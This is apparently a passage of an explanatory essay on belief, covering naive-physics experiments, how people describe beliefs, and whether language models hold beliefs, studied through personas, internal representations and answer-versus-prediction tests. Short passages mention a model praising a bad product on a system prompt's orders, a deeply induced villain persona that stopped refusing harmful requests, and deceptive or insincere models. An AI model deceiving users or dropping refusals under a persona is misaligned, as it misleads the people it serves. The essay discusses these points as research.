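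People may also rely on a shared theory when they describe themselves. Stich and Ravenscroft retell a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about a community that has no words for thoughts. A genius named Jones proposes that people speak intelligently because of a kind of silent speech inside them, and teaches the others to explain each other's behaviour in this way. He then trains them to report their own thoughts, applauding when a report fits the speaker's behaviour and frowning when it doesn't. Eventually they can say "I am thinking that it will rain" without first observing themselves. Their reports would sound just like ours, but they would be applying Jones's theory. Sellars didn't claim that this had happened. He wanted to show that people could speak about their own minds as fluently and sincerely as we do and still be mistaken.

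The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* reports some evidence that people do make such mistakes. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people give contrived or made-up explanations of their behaviour in the same situations in which they wrongly predict it. Someone who doesn't know why she did something can still explain it by thinking about why people usually do such things, and she can predict her own behaviour in the same way. If the platitudes leave out the real cause, she will be wrong both times. The two errors could also occur together because she doesn't know the cause and guesses each time, without consulting a theory. In either case, her explanation is weak evidence of why she acted as she did.

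### What the curved paths show

The best-known experiments on how people think about motion relied partly on such explanations. Of the 47 students in the 1980 experiment by McCloskey, Caramazza and Green, 22 had taken one high school physics course and 10 had taken at least one college course. Besides the ball on a string, the students were given problems in which a ball rolled through a curved tube, and they drew its path after it came out. The Christian Science Monitor reported that 33 per cent drew a curve when the tube was shaped like a C, and 51 per cent when it was a spiral. For the ball on a string, 30 per cent had drawn a curve. By Newton's first law the ball should travel in a straight line in all three cases, so at least a fifth of the students must have treated the spiral differently from the string for a reason unrelated to the law.

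McCloskey (1983), in *Naive Theories of Motion*, argued that experience leads people to develop a theory of motion that resembles physics before Newton. He asked 13 people to think aloud as they solved problems, interviewed them at length and concluded that 11 held what he called an impetus theory. According to this theory, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, that keeps it going. The impetus gradually fades, so the object slows down and stops. Some students in the 1980 experiment explained their drawings similarly, saying the tube gave the ball a curving momentum that would eventually run out.

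Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, doubted that people already hold such a theory when they come to a problem. If they did, they should give the same answer to problems that differ only in ways the theory treats as irrelevant. In one experiment, 40 students at Rice University and 20 employees of NASA and the contractor Lockheed worked on four problems, about a tube, a cliff, a pendulum and a rocket. Each problem came in three versions. In one version of the tube problem, Cooke and Breedin added a straight section at the entrance. In another, they turned the drawing so that the exit pointed down the page, though the tube was still supposed to be lying flat on a table. Some people saw animations and others still pictures. Some drew the object's path, and others chose it from four alternatives.

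In two experiments, such features affected both the paths people gave and their explanations for them. Cooke and Breedin found little evidence that an impetus theory played a significant part in either. They concluded that people work out an answer on the spot from cues in the problem and whatever they know, much of which may be correct. On this account, a student might draw a curve because the tube in front of her is curved, and think of impetus only when the interviewer asks her why. The theory people stated in McCloskey's interviews would then be poor evidence of how they had made their predictions.

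McCloskey could reply that people can hold a theory without applying it consistently. Cooke and Breedin's results are evidence against one general theory producing all the answers, but it could still produce some. Different people also make the same mistakes on different problems, which would be surprising if every answer were improvised. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, found that children in preschool and kindergarten did as well as college students when they drew the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, while school-aged children did worse. If children became more accurate as they saw more moving objects, the youngest should have done worst. The result makes more sense if children form a mistaken general idea about motion as they grow up and some later give it up.

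Even if people have a general theory of motion, it may not be the medieval impetus theory. In five experiments on thrown balls, Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of the participants thought a ball went on speeding up after it left the thrower's hand. Under the impetus theory, the ball should slow down, since its impetus starts to fade once the hand lets go. Participants made the same mistake with computer animations of balls thrown at shallow angles, so it wasn't only due to using pencil and paper. People also tended to accept stranger paths when the ball was near the thrower than when it was far away. Hecht and Bertamini suggest that people project their own intentions onto the ball, or even feel that they still have some power over it while it is close.

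### Drawing a path and handling a real object

People may know more about motion than their drawings show. Cooke and Breedin describe a 1986 experiment in which Mary Kaiser, John Jonides and Joanne Alexander replaced the ball and tube with water running through a coiled garden hose. People made fewer mistakes, although the physics was the same. Kaiser and her colleagues thought that familiar problems remind people of things they have seen, and that people use their general ideas about physics, right or wrong, only when a problem brings back no such memory. If so, people will tend to answer an abstract question from their general theory and a familiar one from memories that may contradict that theory.

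Some people also make the mistake when they act. Cooke and Breedin report that when Michael McCloskey and Deborah Kohl had people push a puck through a curved tube, a quarter of them moved it in a way that suggested they expected it to keep curving. In another experiment, some children dealing with a real ball dropped from a moving toy train showed signs of believing that it would fall straight down, when it actually keeps moving forward as it falls. These results make it harder to dismiss the curved drawings as something people produce only on paper.

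Catching a ball gives a different result. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* describes an experiment in which people made the usual mistake about the tube, but were more accurate when they caught a real ball coming out of one. The paper takes this as evidence that the brain uses different methods for perception and for action. Another explanation is that people get more information when they catch a ball. They can see it coming and may correct their reach as it moves, whereas a person pushing a puck has to choose a movement before seeing where the puck will go. If that explains the results, people might go wrong whenever they have to plan ahead, in words or in action, and do better when they can react to what is happening.

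Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by hiding the ball as it leaves the tube and asking people to put a hand where it will arrive. If people still did better than they do on paper, the kind of response would explain the difference. If they put their hand where a curved path would lead, the usual advantage of catching would come from watching the ball. In that case, an observer could use a person's drawing to predict how their hand would first move to catch a visible ball, but not where it would end up.

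### What lessons change

The early experiments suggested that physics courses often fail to change how students think about motion. In *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022) tested this by giving slightly modified versions of three older problems to students at six American universities who had already had lessons on forces. They gave the curved-tube problem to 214 students, and collected 644 answers to a problem about a coin thrown straight up and 429 to one about a pendulum. The typical mistake on the coin problem is to draw an upward arrow on the rising coin for the "force of the throw". Earlier studies had found that between 33 and 75 per cent of people made drawings of this kind.

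Robertson and colleagues compared the drawings with those in the original studies and counted a drawing as this kind of mistake if either of two coders did. This rule favoured high counts, but they still found fewer such drawings than the original studies had on all three problems. For the pendulum, an earlier study had reported 63 per cent. They found 14.5 per cent, even when they counted horizontal arrows in both directions and not just the direction the pendulum was moving. The figure ranged from 4.5 per cent at one university to 36.8 per cent in a course at another.

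Robertson and colleagues don't know why their results are so different. Fewer students may now start with the idea, or other researchers may have read too much into the early studies. Teaching may also have improved, since all the courses drew on research into how students misunderstand physics. The sample probably included too many wealthy and Asian students and too few Black and Latino students to represent the country. They doubt that their changes to the wording explain the difference. They add that if clearer wording removed most of the mistakes, this would also suggest that students held the underlying idea less firmly than people had thought.

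When a student improves her score by drawing a straight line, she may have stopped expecting balls to curve, or she may have learned in a physics course how to answer this kind of question. Problems like those in the lessons can't show which of these happened. A better test would be a task in which nobody has mentioned physics, such as hitting a target with a sling.

Asking physics students how a person would walk out of a spiral maze might also help show whether they think with Newton's law. A person leaving such a maze keeps curving, and college students expect the same of people and balls. In a thesis on the curved-tube problem, Dye suggests that people expect this of balls because they have seen people and animals do it. A student who wrongly answered "in a straight line" about the person would have extended Newton's law to a case that her lessons hadn't covered. Unless she took the question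 for another physics problem, her mistake would be better evidence that she thinks with the law than a correct answer about the ball would be.

A claim can also strongly affect people who have only just heard it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which researchers give smokers cigarettes with or without nicotine, then tell half of each group that theirs contain nicotine and the other half that theirs don't. This separates the effect of the belief from that of the drug. In a 2015 study by Xiaosi Gu and colleagues, believing that a cigarette contained nicotine had a greater effect than the nicotine did, both on craving and on how smokers learned from the gap between the rewards they expected and those they received.

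A smoker who hears that her cigarette contains nicotine learns a fact about that cigarette, and she usually has no reason to doubt it. A physics student who learns a general law still has to recognise that it applies to the ball in front of her, and she may already expect the ball to do something else. These differences might explain why one sentence from an experimenter can change a smoker's craving, while a student can still draw curved paths after a term of lectures. But the two kinds of experiment differ in many other ways too, so neither can show which of these differences matters most.

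### How people describe one another's beliefs

Ordinary speakers also distinguish between kinds of belief, though they may not know it. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2024), in *Evidence for distinct cognitive attitudes of belief in theory of mind*, asked whether people distinguish beliefs that serve to track the truth from beliefs that do something else, such as show loyalty or religious commitment. In their first experiment, 283 American adults each read one of ten short stories, which came in pairs that ended with a character holding the same belief. In one story, John goes to church every Sunday and hears from his preacher about the plagues that God sent to Egypt. In its partner, John reads history at the library and learns about the plagues from an expert. Participants then completed the sentence "John ____ that many Egyptian boys died in a plague" with either "thinks" or "believes".

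Participants were more likely to choose "believes" after the religious story, as in two papers from 2021 that used similar stories. If the researchers coded the two kinds of story as 0 and 1, as is usual, their estimate means that the odds of choosing "believes" were about nine times higher after the religious story. Participants were also less willing to describe the religious belief as a probability, for example by saying that John believed there was a certain percentage chance that the boys had died. Both differences remained when the researchers controlled for how certain John seemed, so "believes" wasn't simply a word for stronger conviction. The kind of story didn't significantly affect whether participants thought John had chosen his belief, or whether they thought he would say that someone who disagreed with him must be mistaken.

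Religious stories might favour "believes" only because people often use the word when they talk about religion. The second experiment, with 332 participants, therefore included stories on other topics. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity. Some participants read that Adam wants to accept whatever is true and would accept John's guilt if he saw strong evidence. Others read that he wants to be a loyal friend and would have trouble accepting John's guilt even with strong evidence. Participants were again more likely to choose "believes" for the loyal Adam, with odds about three times higher on the same assumption. They were also less willing to describe his belief as a probability, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how important the belief seemed to his identity.

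The results on choice were harder to interpret. Participants agreed more strongly that the loyal Adam had deliberately chosen his belief, but also that the truth-seeking Adam could choose to give his up. Vesga and colleagues drew no conclusion from these results.

In the second experiment's stories, the two Adams had different reasons for their belief, different goals and different reactions to evidence, so it is hard to say which of these differences mattered. The sentence that participants completed also began differently, with "based on the evidence he has" in one version and "Given these feelings" in the other. The mention of evidence may have made "thinks" sound more natural. An experiment that kept the sentence the same and changed one feature of the story at a time would give a clearer answer.

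The experiments are about how people describe beliefs, which can differ from what the beliefs are like. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns against confusing the word "belief" with the mental state. It notes that in many languages "I believe that" can signal either a faith-like conviction or some uncertainty. Vesga and colleagues suggest that people may distinguish two kinds of belief because there really are two, but they accept that their evidence for this is indirect.

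John and Adam never act against what they say, so the experiments don't show what people would say about Juliet. If speakers choose between "thinks" and "believes" by what a belief is for, they might say she "thinks" the races are equal when they have her reading of the research in mind, and "believes" it when they have her politics in mind. Neither choice would depend on how she grades her students. So the pattern Vesga and colleagues found seems to follow a different distinction from Schwitzgebel's, which is between judgment and belief.

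There may also be only one kind of belief, which something else sometimes keeps evidence from changing. Vesga and colleagues mention this rival explanation, which philosophers call masking. On this view, Adam has an ordinary belief that John is innocent, and his loyalty prevents him from giving the evidence its proper weight. The two explanations predict different things if the friendship ends for an unrelated reason. If loyalty was only masking an ordinary belief, Adam should then respond to the evidence against John as anyone else would. If he held a different kind of belief, one whose purpose was to support the friendship, he might drop it without looking at the evidence.

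## Whether a language model can have beliefs apart from its answers

Adam's friends can judge what he believes about John by watching whether he lends John money or leaves him alone with the cash box, rather than relying on what he says. A chatbot produces text whether someone asks it for Newton's laws or for help aiming a sling, so it is less obvious what it could believe apart from its answers. A belief might be a wider pattern in the text a model produces, or something inside the model that helps produce the text. Looking for one might also be a mistake, if the model is only playing a character who has opinions.

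### Belief as a pattern in text

Schwitzgebel has adapted his dispositional account of belief to language models. He leaves out conscious experience, counts only producing text as action, and calls the resulting state belief*. A model that believes* a claim consistently states it when asked. It also tends to state the claim when it is relevant to another question, and it rarely denies the claim or claims ignorance. When the claim and the model's other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to the text it is writing, it usually draws that conclusion and believes* it too.

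A model might recite Newton's third law on request, but have the truck push harder than the car whenever it works out the damage in a collision. Such a model endorses the law without believing* it. Schwitzgebel thought that GPT-4 might believe* that Paris is the capital of France, because it disagreed when he suggested that the capital was Nice, and it recommended places other than Paris to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He did not think it believed* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, because its answers about this were less consistent.

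The asterisk leaves open whether a model believes anything in the full human sense, which may involve consciousness. Schwitzgebel expects most people to drop the asterisk in speech, especially once robots run on language models and we need to say which robot knows what is behind a closed door. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. In the Simons Foundation's abstract for his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says we can understand the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

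According to the version of interpretationism that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman stated in 2025, quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Schwitzgebel can check one claim at a time, but an interpretationist has to attribute beliefs and desires together. For example, a model that praises a bad vacuum cleaner may think the machine is good and want to be honest, or think it is bad and want to make the sale its system prompt asks for. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman suggest that models generally want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and take on further goals from the prompt. An observer who accepts this can discount the praise when the prompt asks for a sales pitch.

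Almost any behaviour fits some combination of beliefs and desires, so much depends on what it means for a hypothesis to explain behaviour "well enough". Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that, roughly, a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it is sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and predicts accurately enough across a wide range of possible circumstances. The hypothesis that a model has a certain belief would fail this test if it predicted only what the model says in interviews.

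If a system has beliefs whenever we can predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it, a thermometer might have them, since anyone can predict its reading by supposing that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to report this. As *AI Wellbeing* explains, Daniel Dennett avoids this result by counting a system as having beliefs only if beliefs and desires explain its behavior better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. For a language model, the competing explanation is that it continues text the way similar text continues in its training data. Both explanations predict that the model will recite Newton's third law, but they may differ on what it will say about a collision that nobody has written about.

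Smolin and Wilder predicted the most capable models' responses well from a single inferred degree of belief, but their predictions were much worse for weaker models. They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Belief as something inside the model

Other philosophers want to know what produces the pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They point out that a model might represent the world in some way but behave too haphazardly to count as having beliefs. Storing information isn't enough for belief either. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that people can learn about the world from a model simply because its internal states contain the information. People can learn from an encyclopedia in the same way, even though it has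 no beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model because they consider its behaviour a poor guide to its beliefs. To find out which of two events a person thinks more likely, we can offer her a dollar if one happens or a dollar if the other does, and see which she picks. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and alter all of its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Herrmann and Levinstein want to find a representation of truth in these activations that separates sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. They set four requirements for counting such a representation as a belief, each of which can be met by degrees.

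An internal representation of what a model believes should be accurate on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, such as the capitals of countries, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein don't ask for accuracy on every subject. Somebody trying to understand a foreign speaker starts by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, but not that she is right about monetary policy. Accuracy can mislead, however, because the true sentences in such a test are usually also ones that most Westerners accept and that anyone can verify online. A researcher could therefore mistake a representation of what texts commonly say for one of what the model takes to be true.

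The representation should also be coherent. If it marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should mark the two joined by "and" as true, in either order, and "Paris is not in France" as false. Some early methods for reading beliefs from activations became unreliable when sentences contained "not". Researchers can test for coherence even when they don't know the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Yet coherence isn't enough to identify the model's beliefs, because a representation of what most Westerners believe, or of what is true in some imaginary world, may be just as coherent.

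Uniformity means the model represents truth in the same way on every subject, so a method of reading it developed on the locations of cities also works on the sizes of numbers. Researchers could then use that method to discover what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might represent truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no single representation of truth to read.

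Finally, the model has to use the representation when it decides what to write. Suppose a user is leaving the house in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. If the representation affected only its answer to "Do umbrellas keep people dry?", there would be much less reason to call it a belief. Such tests are harder when nobody knows what a model is trying to do, since a deceptive model benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

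Schwitzgebel would say that a model believes* Newton's third law if it relied on the law in every kind of text, regardless of what researchers found inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein would find it less useful to speak of belief if nothing inside the model met their requirements. But they accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations, and say they chose theirs partly because they had so little behaviour to study. So they disagree with Schwitzgebel partly about where the best evidence lies, and could agree with him more as more of models' behaviour becomes available to study.

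### Assertions as role play

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and people came to track the truth in the process, at least on some subjects. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

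Shanahan and his colleagues have also described what chatbots do as role play. On this view, a model can play many characters, and the assistant who answers questions is one of them. When the assistant says that a truck and a car push on each other equally in a collision, the model is producing a line that suits that character. The same model can then write a bystander who insists that the truck pushed harder. The two lines conflict, but on this view the model is not contradicting itself, just as a novelist doesn't contradict herself when her characters disagree.

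A novelist also has opinions of her own, which we can ask about when she isn't writing. It is doubtful that a model has anything comparable. Beckmann and Butlin note that the role-play view could be read as denying that any individual is there at all, since the model is deeply unlike an agent and its characters don't last. They think this underestimates how stable some of the characters are, and cite the persona selection model, which Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to work out which character suits the context, and post-training then makes it favour the helpful assistant.

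A model can also play a character more or less deeply. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, talked like a villain but still refused harmful requests. A model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not refuse them.

Calling an assertion a performance doesn't settle whether the model believes it. An actor playing a doctor stops performing when someone in the audience really collapses. But if a model relied on a claim in every task and under every pressure that researchers could devise, calling this a performance wouldn't change how they should expect the model to behave. By Schwitzgebel's standard, the model would believe* the claim.

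Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also connects conversation with chatbots to make-believe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right kinds of intention, which models can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model that produces the words of Newton's third law hasn't stated the law, and so hasn't endorsed it. We could still ask whether the rest of its output, as we read it, fits the law.

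### The argument from training text

Whichever account of belief is right, there is a reason to distrust a model's answer when the question is about a well-known theory:

1. The model's training text contains passages that state the theory.
2. A model could learn to give the theory's answer from those passages alone.
3. So it would probably give that answer whether or not it relied on the theory in other tasks.
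4. So the answer by itself does little to show that the model relies on the theory.

It isn't enough that the answer *could* have come from the passages. A model that had learned only the passages must also be about as likely to give the answer as one that used the theory widely. Bayes' rule says how much an answer should change an observer's mind:

(odds after the answer) = (odds before) × P(answer if the model relies on the theory) / P(answer if it doesn't)

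Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model relies on Newton's third law. In this invented example, a model that relies on the law might recite it correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't might do so 95 per cent of the time. A correct recitation then raises the observer's probability only to 51 per cent. Suppose she asks instead for a story about a collision, and that 90 per cent of models that rely on the law would apply it correctly there, against 15 per cent of the others. A correct story would raise her probability from 50 per cent to 86. A failure to recite the law would lower her probability from 50 per cent to 17. A wrong answer can therefore be good evidence that a model lacks a belief, even when a correct answer is poor evidence that it has one.

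*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied a question on which the training text contains a famous theory. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that asserting "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd, although both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts something represents herself as believing it. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense when a character called Robin sincerely said them. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

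Paraphrasing the sentences didn't make the models more willing to accept them, so their reluctance was not just memory for a string of words. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points among models that reasoned before answering and 40 among those that didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the same change of setting raised acceptance by 6 and 15 points, respectively.

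These answers alone don't show that the models understood why the sentence is absurd. Zheng and colleagues also asked what Robin could say in various situations and, separately, which situations she could be in if she said a given sentence. Suppose Robin has evidence that it is raining but doesn't believe it. The models answered that she could say only that it isn't raining. Yet when told that she had said "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", they answered that she might be in that very situation. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling the paradox and applying a rule about it. One family of models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning.

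A model can give sensible answers to reworded questions and questions about new settings while still drawing on a theory it has read about. But applying a rule successfully to so many sentences takes more than repeating a passage. The models applied the theory when judging Robin's sentences but failed to apply it when inferring her state of mind from what she said.

The fact that a model learned a theory from training text is no reason to think it lacks the wider pattern. A physics student also learns Newton's laws from a book, and she may then release a sling at the right moment. Where she learned the laws doesn't determine how widely she uses them. A model's training text also contains worked problems and engineers' reports that rely on the laws without stating them, and a model could learn to rely on them from those. Concluding from a model's answer that it merely repeats a theory is the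 same mistake as concluding that it believes the theory, since both infer the rest of the model's conduct from one answer.

The argument is also weaker when no text contains the answer. Lederman and Mahowald partly defend the idea that models, like photocopiers or printing presses, pass on content but can't create any. Even a new sentence, they argue, may inherit its meaning from what people have written. But models can use new names for new things, and it is harder to see how those names could inherit their reference. An interpretationist can explain such cases more simply by saying that the model has beliefs and intentions. Similarly, no book contains the answer to who is lying in a game that has just begun. A model may have read advice on spotting liars, but it still has to apply that advice to these players.

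### Whose belief it is

An answer and a choice can conflict only if they belong to the same believer. Juliet's colleagues know that the same woman defends equality and grades the essays. Finding such a conflict in a language model requires deciding whether the believer is the weights, an instance or a persona.

If the weights are what holds the beliefs, an answer in one conversation can conflict with a choice in any other, and such mismatches will be very common because the same weights produce characters as different as the assistant, the bystander and the villain. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects this option, as do Goldstein and Lederman, because a model behaves too differently in different contexts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that something can have beliefs only if it can change them in response to strong counter-evidence.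 A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, though it can take in new information during a conversation. Helton's argument could therefore leave models with occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones.

An instance could still have dispositional beliefs for as long as the conversation lasts. If a user mentions that she is allergic to nuts, and the model leaves nuts out of a recipe twenty messages later, the instance held that belief in between, while they were discussing something else.

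Beckmann and Butlin favour instances over weights or hardware as the holders of beliefs. They count the model's activity in one conversation as a single instance wherever it runs, because a data centre in New York may compute one reply and a centre in Texas the next. On this view, the model can give conflicting answers in two conversations while each answer matches the beliefs of the instance that gave it. If one user tells the model that a minister has resigned and another says that she is staying, each instance may reasonably believe its own user.

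That complicates experiments that ask a direct question in one conversation and set a task in another to keep the answer from influencing the task. The experimenter is comparing two believers and has to assume that they believe much the same things. Smolin and Wilder provide some support for this assumption. In their experiment with shared reasoning, each model reasoned about a case five separate times, and about half the variation in the probabilities it then gave depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Even so, responses that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped predict those that followed another, though not as well as responses that shared the same reasoning did.

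A service may also switch to a different model partway through a conversation. Chalmers identifies the believer with the whole thread, so he could count it as a mismatch if the new model acted against what the old one said. Beckmann and Butlin would say that one believer had replaced another. They cite an experiment in which Claude, asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the line. If another model took over after the opening words, "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

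The persona in a conversation can change while the model stays the same. Chalmers has received emails from people who say that their long exchanges with a chatbot have brought out a conscious being, which he calls Aura. Suppose the assistant denied being conscious at the start of such a conversation and Aura claims to be conscious at the end. If the believer is the instance, it has contradicted itself or changed its mind, but if each persona is a separate believer, Aura disagrees with the assistant.

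Beckmann and Butlin leave both options open. They compare the change to that of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain but whom everyone still considers the same man. Aura can also draw on everything the assistant said and represented earlier, which makes it odd to call her a new individual. But a persona's beliefs and values fit together better than those of an instance that passes through several personas, and a persona can last from one reply to the next. In a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin altered the model's internal record of Aura's earlier replies but left the text unchanged. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it always called itself a "ghost in the machine" if the record was intact and a language model if the record was altered.

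A persona might also extend across conversations, so that every instance of the assistant belonged to one believer. The assistant's answer in one conversation could then conflict with its choice in another, but not with anything Aura or a bystander said. This may be closest to what people mean when they ask what Claude believes, although *This Is So Claude!* (2026) doubts that the everyday notion of an AI includes the patterns of activation that researchers use to tell personas apart. The believer could accept in one conversation that the minister had resigned and deny it in another. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because she has had different experiences. A tester would therefore have to check that both conversations gave the assistant the same information before calling the difference a mismatch.

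If personas are the believers, researchers can easily explain away a mismatch between a model's answers and its choices by attributing the choice to another persona. Beckmann and Butlin limit this by counting a character as a persona only if it is stable and researchers can identify it again, and they are most confident that the assistant is one. When the assistant recites Newton's third law and then, still as the assistant, advises a user as if the truck in a collision pushed harder, nothing suggests that another persona gave the advice.

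## Tests that compare a model's answers with its choices and predictions

A mismatch between what a model says about collisions and how it advises a user can have ordinary causes. A tester has to rule these out before concluding that the model's beliefs differ from the theory it endorses.

### Other explanations of a mismatch

The model may be insincere, stating one claim to suit its system prompt or audience and relying on another in its work. A tester can change the system prompt and the apparent audience to see whether the answer changes.

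A model may also believe a claim but be unable to work out how to act on it. A tester can check for this by telling the model the claim, for example that a coin is fair, and seeing whether it can do the rest of the task.

Sometimes the two questions are about different propositions. Suppose a ten-tonne truck hits a one-tonne car. By Newton's third law, they exert equal forces on each other, but the same force changes the car's speed ten times as fast, so the people in the car are in more danger. A model that states the law and then tells a user she would be safer in the truck hasn't contradicted itself, though a careless tester might count this as a mismatch.

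Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed models' scores by ten percentage points or more. A mismatch between an answer and a choice is therefore interesting only if it is larger than the difference between two wordings of the same question.

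A model's answer and its choice can also disagree by chance, because models usually pick their words partly at random. If a model gives the Newtonian response 70 per cent of the time in every task, its answer and its choice will disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of trials. Repeating each prompt several times shows how much disagreement to expect from chance.

### Answering a question and continuing a text

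Mondal and colleagues tested open-weight models that were among the best of their size in May 2024. To get a stated answer, they asked, for example, for the probability that a fair die would land on 2, and offered several fractions to choose from. To get a revealed belief, they gave the model a short text about the same die that broke off after "The die lands on face" and measured the probability the model gave each number as the next token. A model that treated a six-sided die as fair should give each number a probability of 1/6.

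For a single die, the stated answers were almost always right, but the predictions usually favoured 1. When the text described a random choice between lettered options, the predictions favoured A even more strongly. Llama 3 70B's predictions favoured "Left" over "Right" when the text described both as equally likely, and naming "Right" first did not produce an equally strong preference for "Right". If the text mentioned an earlier roll, the predictions for the next roll shifted towards or away from that number, even when the text stated that the earlier roll made no difference. Models trained to follow instructions predicted no better than the versions without this training. This fits the suspicion that post-training can change a model's stated answers more than what it relies on elsewhere.

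Chance can't explain these results, because Mondal and colleagues read the probabilities directly instead of sampling words. But the question is about how likely a die is to land on 1, whereas the next-token probability after the unfinished sentence is about how likely a text is to say that it did, and the two may differ. People who write about dice may go through the faces in order, or use 1 as an example. A model that had learned this would favour 1 in its predictions, yet might still treat the die as fair in a bet. Mondal and colleagues say that the probabilities reflect the model's exact beliefs, which is too strong unless these are only beliefs about text.

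Next-token probabilities can also mislead because the same outcome can be written in several ways. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "four" 0.3 and "5" 0.35. A researcher looking only at digits would conclude that the model predicts 5, although it gives 4 a total probability of 0.6. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) calls this problem surface form competition and tries to reduce it by fixing the answer format and checking several formats.

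Katz also uses next-token probabilities to measure how a model would rate something without having it write an answer. The method computes the surprisal, −log p, for each point on a scale from 1 to 5, where p is the probability the model gives that point. The point with the lowest surprisal is the model's preferred rating, and the more evenly the probability is spread over the scale, the less certain the rating is. In tasks such as spotting figurative language, this uncertainty tended to be greater for ambiguous sentences. The method avoids any explanation that a model might make up after reaching its answer, but the rating is still a prediction of what comes next in a text.

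In some of the dice problems, the models' predictions were better than their answers. When the text said that the result was even and greater than 2, ten of the eleven models in one comparison chose a wrong probability at least 95 per cent of the time. Yet most of them predicted the result fairly well. Across these ten models, the largest error in the probability of any one number ranged from 0.02 to 0.36. The other model, Yi 1.5 34B, always answered correctly but had the worst predictions, with an error of 0.40. A model can therefore fail at either task while succeeding at the other. These figures can't be used to measure how much better the predictions were, because choosing a wrong answer and giving an outcome the wrong probability are different kinds of error.

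### Definitions without use, and predictions without a law

Teachers use a few well-chosen questions to check whether a student understands a concept, because people who can answer those can usually handle other questions about it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that this inference often fails for language models. It reports that models can answer these "keystone questions" correctly without understanding the concept, so a test written for people may credit a model with abilities it lacks.

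A model might say that a sonnet has fourteen lines and then write one with sixteen. It may have lost count, so this alone wouldn't show that it has a different idea of what a sonnet is. A tester could also ask it to sort other people's poems into sonnets and non-sonnets, and to correct a sonnet that is too long. If it treated sixteen-line poems as sonnets in all of these tasks, it would have a stable concept that conflicts with its definition. If it accepted sixteen lines in one task and rejected them in another, it would have no single belief that could conflict with its definition. Psychologists studying the curved paths also had to ask whether students had a theory of motion or improvised an answer to each problem.

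Good predictions don't show that a model relies on a particular law. Babylonian astronomers could predict eclipses from a cycle of about eighteen years, long before anybody had a theory of gravity. A model trained on records of planetary positions might likewise learn to predict where each planet will be next month without learning anything like Newton's laws.

To tell these apart, a tester needs a case in which the pattern and the law lead to different answers. Newton's law of gravitation implies that the time a planet takes to orbit its star is proportional to the square root of a³/M, where a is its average distance from the star and M is the star's mass. If the sun were twice as heavy and the earth stayed at the same distance, a year would last 365/√2, or about 258 days. A model that had learned only the usual timetable would have no basis for shortening the year. As with physics students,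 the tester should also try the change in a task that doesn't look like a physics problem, such as planning the harvests in a story.

### Confidence and action

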